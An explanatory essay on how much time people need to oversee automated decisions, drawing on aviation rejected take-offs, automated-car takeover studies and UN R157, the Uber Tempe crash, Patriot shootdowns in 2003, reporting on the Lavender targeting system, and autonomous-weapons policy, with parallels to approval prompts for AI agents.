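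In 1993, the industry released the Takeoff Safety Training Aid, which contains the FAA's guide. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010), from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, examined whether the training package had helped. It covers 135 accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. In 90% of them, the aircraft did not stop on the runway. The rate among all late rejections is probably lower, because the sample leaves out those that ended harmlessly.

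The rate of these events per take-off fell by about 25% after the training aid came out, but better engines and tyres may have contributed. Pilots' judgement seems to have changed less. Van Es classed 51% of rejections as wrong before the aid came out and 44% after, but the share that was impossible to classify rose from 16% to 24%. Among the rejections that could be classified, the share classed as wrong fell only from 60% to 58%.

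Slow reactions explain some of the late stops. In 17% of the earlier cases and 11% of the later ones, the crew decided before V1 to stop but began only after it. Van Es describes a 1970 simulator study by the airline Qantas in which pilots did not know that an engine would fail just before V1. In 14% of the trials, at least two seconds passed before anyone called out the failure. In 35%, the pilot then took at least another two seconds to react. In a later simulator study, pilots responded faster as the aircraft gained speed, but more slowly again near V1. They may have needed the extra time to work out whether they could still stop.

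In the other 83% and 89% of cases, the crew decided to stop only after V1, when the rule is to continue. Some of these pilots were probably still making sense of something that had happened before V1. Others may have been relying on the rule's one exception, which allows a pilot to stop after V1 if the aircraft seems unsafe or unable to fly. Van Es found that pilots have little guidance on what "unsafe" means. At Frankfurt, a burst tyre caused stronger vibration than the captain had ever felt. The captain concluded that the aircraft couldn't safely fly and managed to stop on the runway.

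Investigators also find it hard to judge whether a pilot was right to reject a take-off after V1. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a Boeing 737 whose first officer began to do so, believing the aircraft was unsafe to fly. The aircraft stopped 500 metres before the end of the runway, and the Dutch Safety Board neither faulted nor condoned the decision.

### Pilot or computer

If people struggle with this decision in the last second or two, a computer might do better. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, analysed the choice mathematically in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999). In his model, a warning of engine failure, which may be false, appears during take-off. The pilot needs time to notice it, decide and act, and may misjudge whether it is correct. A pilot who can't tell follows a policy of either trusting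 the warning and treating the engine as failed, or distrusting it and treating the engine as working. The harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the situation.

Inagaki compared the expected cost of leaving the decision to the pilot with that of giving it to a computer.

| When the warning comes | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| Closer to V1 | It depends on the situation |
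| Almost at V1, when only the computer could begin to stop in time | It depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, when neither could | The computer, which always continues |

The pilot's advantage at low speed probably comes from recognising some false warnings. In the last case, the computer has the advantage because the pilot sometimes fails to realise that it is too late to stop. Suppose continuing causes 1 unit of harm, an overrun causes 100, and the pilot wrongly tries to stop one time in twenty. The pilot's expected harm is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, against 1 for the computer, which always continues. The harm figures are invented, but a computer with the correct speed and V1 does better whenever an overrun is worse than continuing and the pilot sometimes makes this mistake.

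Inagaki concludes that airlines should neither fully automate the decision to reject a take-off nor always leave it to the pilot. Under Inagaki's model, when a pilot can't tell whether a warning is true, the better choice is to distrust it and continue. A US airline also teaches its pilots to lean towards continuing when the aircraft is at high speed, according to training material quoted by van Es.

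A less drastic remedy is to change the message. A pilot who sees "Engine Failure" should stop if the plane is below V1 and continue if it is above, so the pilot has to consider the speed to know how to respond. *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) reports an experiment in which a display reading "Go" or "Abort" worked better than an "Engine Failure" caution. The paper also notes that "Abort" may be right when it appears but dangerous a second later, which could weaken pilots' trust in the display.

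In the model, a "Go" message lets the pilot do as well as the computer when it is too late for either to stop, but it doesn't help when only the computer is fast enough to stop. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reports that in experiments by the same three researchers, decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could shift between pilot and computer. The chapter gives no figure for the difference, so it is hard to say how much accuracy would be lost if pilots kept final authority.

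Inagaki also tested the wider idea on 30 students who ran a simulated heating plant with leaking and breaking pipes. The students had far more accidents when the computer could act only on their orders than when it could also send a repair crew or shut the plant down by itself. But when the warnings were less reliable, keeping a person in control helped avoid unnecessary shutdowns. As in the take-off model, the computer's speed helped in an emergency, but the computer was more likely to stop unnecessarily.

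The take-off model covers only warnings of engine failure. In van Es's data, 82% of the late rejections after 1993 had other causes, including wrongly set controls, burst tyres and birds. A computer with good engine sensors may have no more information than the pilot about a loud bang from somewhere under the floor.

Handing authority to the computer in the last second also means giving up the veto, because nobody would have time to use it. Inagaki therefore adds a level 6.5 to the ten-level scale of automation, at which the machine announces what it is about to do and then does it. In a later lecture, *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, Inagaki (2005) argues that automatic life-saving actions are acceptable if the operator approved them beforehand. The operator then makes the check early, while there is still time to think.

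### What the rule depends on

V1 lets the crew do most of the work of the decision before departure. The speed depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather, among other things. The crew can get it from a computer or the airline's dispatchers while the aircraft is parked. The FAA's *SAFO 16008* (2016) warns airlines that wrong or missing data in these calculations could lead to an accident. Poor preparation, including loading errors, accounted for about 15% of the 97 overruns.

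Pilots also have fewer reasons to stop as the aircraft speeds up. At many airlines, they stop for any fault or warning up to about 80 or 100 knots. From there to V1, they stop only for an engine failure or something that affects safe handling. Most modern aircraft hold back minor warnings, typically from 80 knots until the aircraft has climbed to 1,500 feet. A pilot who gets a warning in that period knows it matters and has fewer possibilities to consider.

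Practice is important because rejected take-offs are so rare. Van Es estimates that a long-haul pilot may face one only once in 25 years, usually at low speed. Pilots rehearse in simulators, but the exercises often feature engine failures, so they prepare crews poorly for the more common causes of a late stop. Pilots can also make mistakes in routine movements. Masson quotes an account of a take-off from Gatwick in June 2024 in *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun*. When the automated voice called "V1", the first officer pulled back the thrust levers instead of moving a hand to the control column. The aircraft stopped with about 700 metres of runway left, and the first officer, who had experience on the type, could not explain the action.

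An AI agent's task usually lacks most of these supports. The point of no return is clear when the agent is about to permanently delete 1,240 files, but a long job may contain dozens of irreversible steps that nobody has marked in advance. The agent can count the files and look for a backup before it starts, but it can't calculate whether the user will need any of those files next year. There is rarely a short list of reasons to refuse, and a user who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has probably never practiced stopping a harmful one.

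The user also lacks a safe way to continue. A pilot can continue a take-off if an engine fails after V1 because the manufacturer has shown in tests that the aircraft can climb without it. Nobody has run equivalent tests for an agent halfway through reorganising a drive, so a fixed cut-off for human approval could commit the user to finishing a job that has already gone wrong. However, most agents can stop and wait for an answer, so their users seldom have to decide as quickly as a pilot during take-off.

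## Taking back control of an automated car

Unlike most AI agents, an automated car usually can't wait for an answer. At 120 km/h (75 mph) it covers 33 metres a second, so if it reaches something it can't handle, the driver may have to take control while it is still moving. How well drivers do this depends partly on where they were looking beforehand, and only some systems let them look away.

### Watching the road or waiting for a request

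SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into levels that are separate from the ten-level scale described earlier. In a level 2 car, the automation steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to step in at once. In a level 3 car, the driver can read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. The United Nations has separate rules for each level. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers systems that only assist the driver, and *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that can keep to their lane for long periods without the driver's help.

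A level 3 driver's time budget for taking over starts with an alarm. A level 2 driver may hear no alarm, because the automation may not detect its own mistake, but a level 2 driver who is watching the road already knows where the other cars are. One who looks away lacks that knowledge and may still hear no alarm.

### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) tested how much warning a distracted driver needs. BMW employees sat in a moving simulator while the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no watching, and gave them a visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded as the vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing a crash that blocked the lane. The drivers could brake or move into the empty middle lane.

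Fifteen drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and 13 had 7 seconds. Another 13 people drove the same road by hand, with no screen task and no alarm.

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Average time before steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| The same, for people driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

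Drivers given two seconds less warning began to brake about a second sooner after it, but they had only 2.9 seconds left at that point, compared with 3.9 seconds for the other group. Drivers with the longer warning therefore spent about half of the extra time getting ready and had the other half left for the manoeuvre.

Gold and colleagues conclude that a shorter warning makes people react faster but drive worse. Drivers given 5 seconds of warning braked more and checked their mirrors and blind spot less often. Three of them came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a car in the blind spot could have caused a collision.

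The acceleration figures, which measure how hard people braked or swerved, are weaker evidence. The difference between 6.8 and 5.7 could easily be chance, and a gap in that direction would appear even if both groups had equally good judgement, because drivers who start braking closer to an obstacle must brake harder. At 120 km/h, a driver who starts braking 2.9 seconds from an obstacle has 98 metres to stop, which takes a steady deceleration of 5.7 m/s². A driver who starts 3.9 seconds away has 130 metres and needs only 4.3 m/s². Missed mirror checks and needless stops are better evidence about judgement, but they come from very few people.

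Looking away had a clearer effect than having two fewer seconds to react. Distracted drivers with 7 seconds braked or swerved about twice as hard as people driving by hand with 5 seconds. The extra time did not make up for having to work out what was happening. But the group driving by hand with 5 seconds had only five people, and one of them seems to have reacted before the crash came into view.

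Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, report that earlier takeover requests let drivers respond more safely to conflicts.

### How quickly drivers respond

The evidence on how quickly drivers take over is much stronger than the evidence on how well they do it. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Most of the studies put people in a simulator and measured the time between an alarm or hazard and the driver's first response. The average was 2.7 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. In studies that compared a short time budget with a long one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to respond with the long one.

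Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant. In the table's baseline case, a level 3 driver is looking at a screen with both hands free when an alarm sounds. The hazard is urgent, typically a collision no more than 8 seconds away, and there is no other traffic to consider.

| Change from the baseline | Estimated average response time |
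|---|---|
| None | 2.15 s |
| Moderate urgency, such as a collision 8 to 15 seconds away | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 s |
| The driver has no visual task | 1.95 s |
| The driver must consider other traffic | 2.58 s |
| The request makes no sound | 2.66 s |
| The request also vibrates | 1.80 s |

Holding a phone slows drivers in taking back control more than looking at a screen does. Moving the hands back to the wheel may take longer than noticing the alarm, so a fixed screen could be safer than an equally absorbing handheld one.

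Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, partly because they choose to. They may check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, which shouldn't count against them. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers given a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds on average. A quick response can be a bad sign, because it often means the driver had no time for anything else. Zhang and colleagues measured only speed, but they note that several studies with short time budgets or high mental workload found fast, hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering. They recommend longer-range sensors, which would give drivers more time, over attempts to make drivers react faster.

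Several features of the experiments probably make drivers look quicker than they would be on the road. People responded about a second faster the second time they took over, and most of the studies tested the same people under more than one condition. The averages excluded drivers who never reacted, which makes drivers look quicker especially when they had little time to take over. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator know that they can't get hurt.

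Response times also vary widely. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment in which 26 people took control of a simulated car at 70 mph when nothing was urgent. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, although the slowest might have hurried in an emergency.

Researchers disagree about how much time a driver needs to take back control. Zhang and colleagues describe one earlier review that considered less than 7 seconds too little for a fully distracted driver, and another that judged 10 seconds adequate. They do not recommend a figure themselves, because accidents may depend on extremely slow responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep.

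### The last six seconds in Tempe

In March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records and a camera that faced the operator.

Uber had designed the car to drive a fixed route by itself, but the system was still under development. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so she had the same duties as a level 2 driver. She was streaming a television show on her phone. Shortly before 10 pm, a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph.

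| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and still predicts no collision | Looking down |
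| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back emergency braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

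Every time the system changed its classification, it discarded its record of where the pedestrian had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and never detected that she was crossing the road. Its software also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies during that second, but the car gave her no signal that it had begun, so she had to notice the hazard herself. After that second, the car would brake hard only if braking could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently.

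An alarm at the start of the delay would probably also have come too late. In the study by Gold and colleagues, distracted drivers given a 5-second warning took about 2.1 seconds to brake. With that reaction time, the operator would have started braking almost a second after the impact.

The NTSB calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. It could have stopped in time only if braking had begun about two seconds before the impact, when the car's software still predicted no collision and the operator was looking down. Slowing down without stopping might also have avoided the collision, because the pedestrian was moving across the car's path. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its own emergency braking system would have responded. Uber had switched that system off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In the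 simulation, Volvo's system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results may be too optimistic.

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, which it considers probably enough. On that estimate, the operator ran short of time mostly because they were looking away. They had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

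The NTSB calls this automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that usually works. The operator had completed the route in automated mode 73 times, and habituation over those months could explain her behaviour. Her attention can't simply have faded during the drive, because she had been streaming video throughout the trip.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that its automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She acted when the car alerted her but failed when she had to find the problem herself, which fits the difference between the two kinds of automation, though one response proves little.

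The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one and rarely reviewed the camera footage. After the crash, it put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and gradually removed the one-second delay.

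### When the driver doesn't respond

UN Regulation 157 addresses some of the same problems by requiring the car to handle the situation if the driver doesn't respond. It applies to automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic by a physical barrier or other means. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a history of the rule, the original 2021 version covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

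The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must respond to a driver's silence in stages.

| Time after the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Give a visual signal, together with a sound or a signal the driver can feel; stop any films or other entertainment on its own screens; keep driving |
| By 4 seconds | Escalate the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel, such as vibration |
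| No earlier than 10 seconds | Begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring the car to a stop, with its hazard lights on |

The driver can still take control during the manoeuvre. The car should normally slow down by no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest place available. If it can travel faster than 60 km/h, it must be able to change lanes to get there, because stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous.

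The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts the minimum risk manoeuvre, but the driver won't always get 10 seconds' notice of a hazard. If a load falls from a truck, for example, and the car can't handle the situation, it must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem, however close the hazard is. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer to avoid it without waiting for the driver. It may also start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. The rule for imminent collisions is almost the reverse of Uber's design, in which the car held back while the operator was supposed to act.

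When the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over, as at a motorway exit, it must leave enough room to stop if the driver never answers. If it keeps a steady speed for 10 seconds and then brakes evenly,

distance needed = speed × 10 seconds + speed² / (2 × deceleration).

At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres before braking and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², or 524 metres in total. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 metres. This timeout rule therefore works only if the system plans the request well before the exit. An AI agent with a deadline would similarly need to leave enough time for a safe fallback.

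The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. It issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must look for signs that the driver is responsive, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it can't confirm at least two of these within 30 seconds, it warns the driver, then issues a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds. These checks should catch a driver who has fallen asleep, but one absorbed in a phone could pass them.

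Ten seconds is more than three times the average response time that Zhang and colleagues found, but less than the slowest drivers in the Southampton experiment took. Those drivers had no escalating alarm. Many would probably have responded faster with one, but they might still not have been ready to drive. When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request, the United Nations rule requires the car to confirm that the driver is attentive before it hands over control. A driver who is looking mainly at the road ahead counts as attentive, but could still be unaware of another car in the blind spot, the danger that Gold and colleagues identified.

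Recent amendments have dealt mainly with other matters. The UN adopted one, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), that limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles. In September 2026, a UN working party approved changes to how national authorities consult each other about cars that will operate in several countries. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement to the original version* (2026) lists these changes for a final vote in March 2027.

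On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A car with nobody at the wheel can't fall back on a takeover request, so its manufacturer has to make it safe without one.

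## Approving or vetoing a weapon's target in seconds

A car can slow down and stop if its driver doesn't respond, but an air-defence crew has no fallback that safe. The crew may die if they wait while a missile approaches, but they may kill the people in a friendly aircraft if they mistake it for a missile and fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, after their computers had identified each one as a missile, and three people died.

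A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles to intercept hostile ones. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes its two modes. The semi-automatic mode is an approval gate, because the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while the automatic mode is a veto window, because the system fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, so the last chance to intervene comes after launch.

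Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more things can be mistaken for a missile, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct every step of an interception. In 1992, Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode but persuaded nobody.

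### One minute for the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew fired at an RAF Tornado that had just begun to descend on its way back to base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, says the crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. Their equipment automatically queried whether the object was friendly and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

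The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. It also found that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The summary doesn't give the crew's decision time, so it is unclear whether waiting until the end of the minute would have been enough.

The crew had a minute to decide, and if the missile had been real, a late decision would have put them at risk. A wrong decision would harm other people.

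The crew also had little information that could have corrected the mistake. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

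### An order with two meanings

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In effect, people again had to approve a launch instead of having a short time to veto it, but they had no separate control for giving that approval.

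Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired a missile, which searched for the nonexistent target and found the F/A-18 instead.

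Hawley thinks the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A separate control for permission to fire might have prevented the launch, even if nobody had more time. The equivalent for the user with 1,240 old files would be an agent that starts deleting them when she clicks "Review".

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director, saying he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. That seems plausible, since the board already knew there was no ballistic missile, and the director had to work that out while one seemed to be approaching.

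The two cases look different when time, classification and trust are considered one by one.

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| More time before firing | Would probably have helped, because the flight path was changing | Might have exposed the false track, but would not have made the order clearer |
| Correct classification | Would have removed the reason to fire | Would have removed the reason to fire |
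| A crew readier to doubt the computer | Might have waited or asked headquarters | Might have questioned the track, but could still have misunderstood the order |

### Why crews trusted the computer

Patriot crews had learned to trust the system long before they had to make a decision in a minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Developers didn't fully fix the problem, and trainers didn't teach crews about it.

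The Army's inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills officers needed to keep track of everything else in the air had faded.

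This overreliance differs from the habit developers form by approving hundreds of commands. US Patriot units fired at only 11 targets in the war, so crews had few chances to get used to requests to fire. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Long quiet periods make it hard to stay alert and give a crew little practice at telling a correct classification from a wrong one.

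Crews also worked amid far more friendly flights than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days of war. When missiles are so rare compared with friendly flights, even a very accurate computer can be wrong in a large share of its alerts. The table assumes that the computer identifies all nine missiles correctly.

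| Friendly flights wrongly identified as missiles | False alerts | Real missiles | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |

The last row matches the launch record, in which 2 of 11 launches hit friendly aircraft. The row is only a rough guide to the computer's accuracy, because many flights never came near a Patriot, others passed several, and crews may have held fire on some false alerts. But it shows how a crew could be right that the system almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile and still have good reason to doubt a given alert.

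### More control, or better crews

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces.

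Immediately after the F/A-18 was shot down, the rules were tightened so that Patriot units could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force, even in self-defence. This reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission. No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so the new rule was never tested against one.

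Hawley is more pessimistic than the board about human control, and thinks a badly trained crew makes an automated system "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require of its operators. The Army changed its training, and instructors now encourage trainees to question the computer's classifications. But as of 2017, training was still too short, crews moved on before they became expert, and similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

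The official inquiries independently criticised the same training and trust in the software that Hawley did. This supports his account, since he had predicted trouble in 1992 and so had some reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation. Hawley also accepts that people can interfere too much. If many missiles attacked at once, a crew that insisted on checking each one could be overwhelmed.

Late checks also caused problems during development. Hawley describes a process in which most serious testing happens just before formal deadlines, when little time or money is left for redesign. A crew with one minute to act can't fix a classification rule that engineers wrote years earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024) also uses the shootdowns as an example of military accidents that begin with how the armed forces buy and develop software.

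### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The Patriot crews had little time because a missile seemed to be approaching. In *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 article in the magazine +972, the journalist Yuval Abraham described much shorter checks, though no missile seemed to be approaching. Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that early in the war officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists.

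One of Abraham's sources said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" for the machine and normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing. They mainly checked that the target was male. According to +972, the army knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none.

Confirming the target's sex could catch a woman listed by mistake, but it couldn't distinguish a militant from a male civil defence worker, even if the officer spent another minute on it. As with the coding agent's prompts, the reviewer needed different evidence, but +972 reported that officers didn't have to examine the raw intelligence.

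Fortune (2024) summarises the officers' explanation for the speed. The list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point, most of them of low importance. Twenty analysts each working ten hours a day would have a combined 200 hours a day to review a list of that length.

| Time per person | Total work | Time for 20 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | about 1 day |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | about 15 days |
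| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | about 93 days |

The number of analysts is invented, and some people on the list may not have become targets. But the calculation shows that the time for each check depends on how many targets commanders want, how soon they want them and how many people they assign to check them. Commanders can change all three, whereas a Patriot crew's time is limited by the speed of the incoming missile.

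Some strikes depend on where a person is at a given moment, and analysts can only check whether civilians are nearby shortly before the strike. But they can usually start checking much earlier whether the person belongs to an armed group, which would leave the last few minutes for facts that may have changed.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military (IDF) disputed this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definitions, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

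The two accounts are partly compatible, because the IDF describes what its rules require and Abraham's sources describe what officers did. The rules could require an independent examination and officers could still complete it in 20 seconds. But the accounts conflict over what the software was for and whether the army allowed officers to adopt its output without a thorough check.

They disagree less about the pace of work. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis for the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests the technology is used more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data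 and inexact approximations. These flaws would undermine even a slow check if analysts used the same data.

The most important figures remain unverified. Abraham's sources are unnamed, and Fortune couldn't confirm their accounts. The 20-second figure comes from one source, so it doesn't establish an average. It is also unclear how anyone measured the 10% error rate, or how often a later check stopped a strike that an officer had approved in seconds. RUSI's analyst notes that outsiders can't fully test the reports unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

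If the 10% error rate is right, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 marked by mistake, and officers who approved every name would approve all of those mistakes.

### How much judgment US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for that judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every case.

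A reasonable argument for this flexibility is that a 30-second minimum might make it impossible to stop some missiles, and might encourage commanders to treat 30 seconds as enough for a decision that needs an hour. But a flexible standard is hard to enforce. Hawley says that an older requirement for "positive human control" of air and missile defence was never clearly defined, and in practice could mean little more than having somebody at the controls.

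The directive also calls for realistic testing and for training and procedures suited to each system, which address several of the failures in 2003. However, it applies only to weapons, so a database that only suggests targets might fall outside it, even if officers approve nearly all of its suggestions.

The policy may change, since an update to the directive was pending in July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which also criticizes the inconsistent use of the term "autonomous weapons". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that month on separate rules in Congress, though a panel's approval doesn't make them law.

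### The decision in Geneva

International rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, agreed in Geneva to start drafting an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. The 128 countries will continue their talks until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). They haven't settled whether the instrument will be legally binding or what it will require, so it is too early to know whether it will address decision time.

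A clear majority had at first supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account of the conference, describes how that proposal weakened as talks due to end on Friday ran into early Saturday. At about 2 am, the draft would have had delegates "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, after Russia objected, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

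The late hour may have made supporters more willing to compromise, but Russia had reportedly come without instructions to accept any negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a text no matter how much time the others have to discuss it.

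## Drug and patent reviewers working to a deadline

The late hour may have weakened the Geneva text, but there is no way to test that with a single conference. Drug regulators and patent offices make thousands of decisions against deadlines, and researchers can check how those decisions turned out. Reviewers have days or months to work, so these cases also show how deadlines affect people who don't have to react in seconds.

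### The review clock for new drugs

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Its application covers the drug's chemistry, trials and manufacturing, and can run to 100,000 pages, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020). FDA reviewers decide whether to approve the drug, which doses and uses to allow, and which warnings the label should carry. They usually settle the label near the end of the review.

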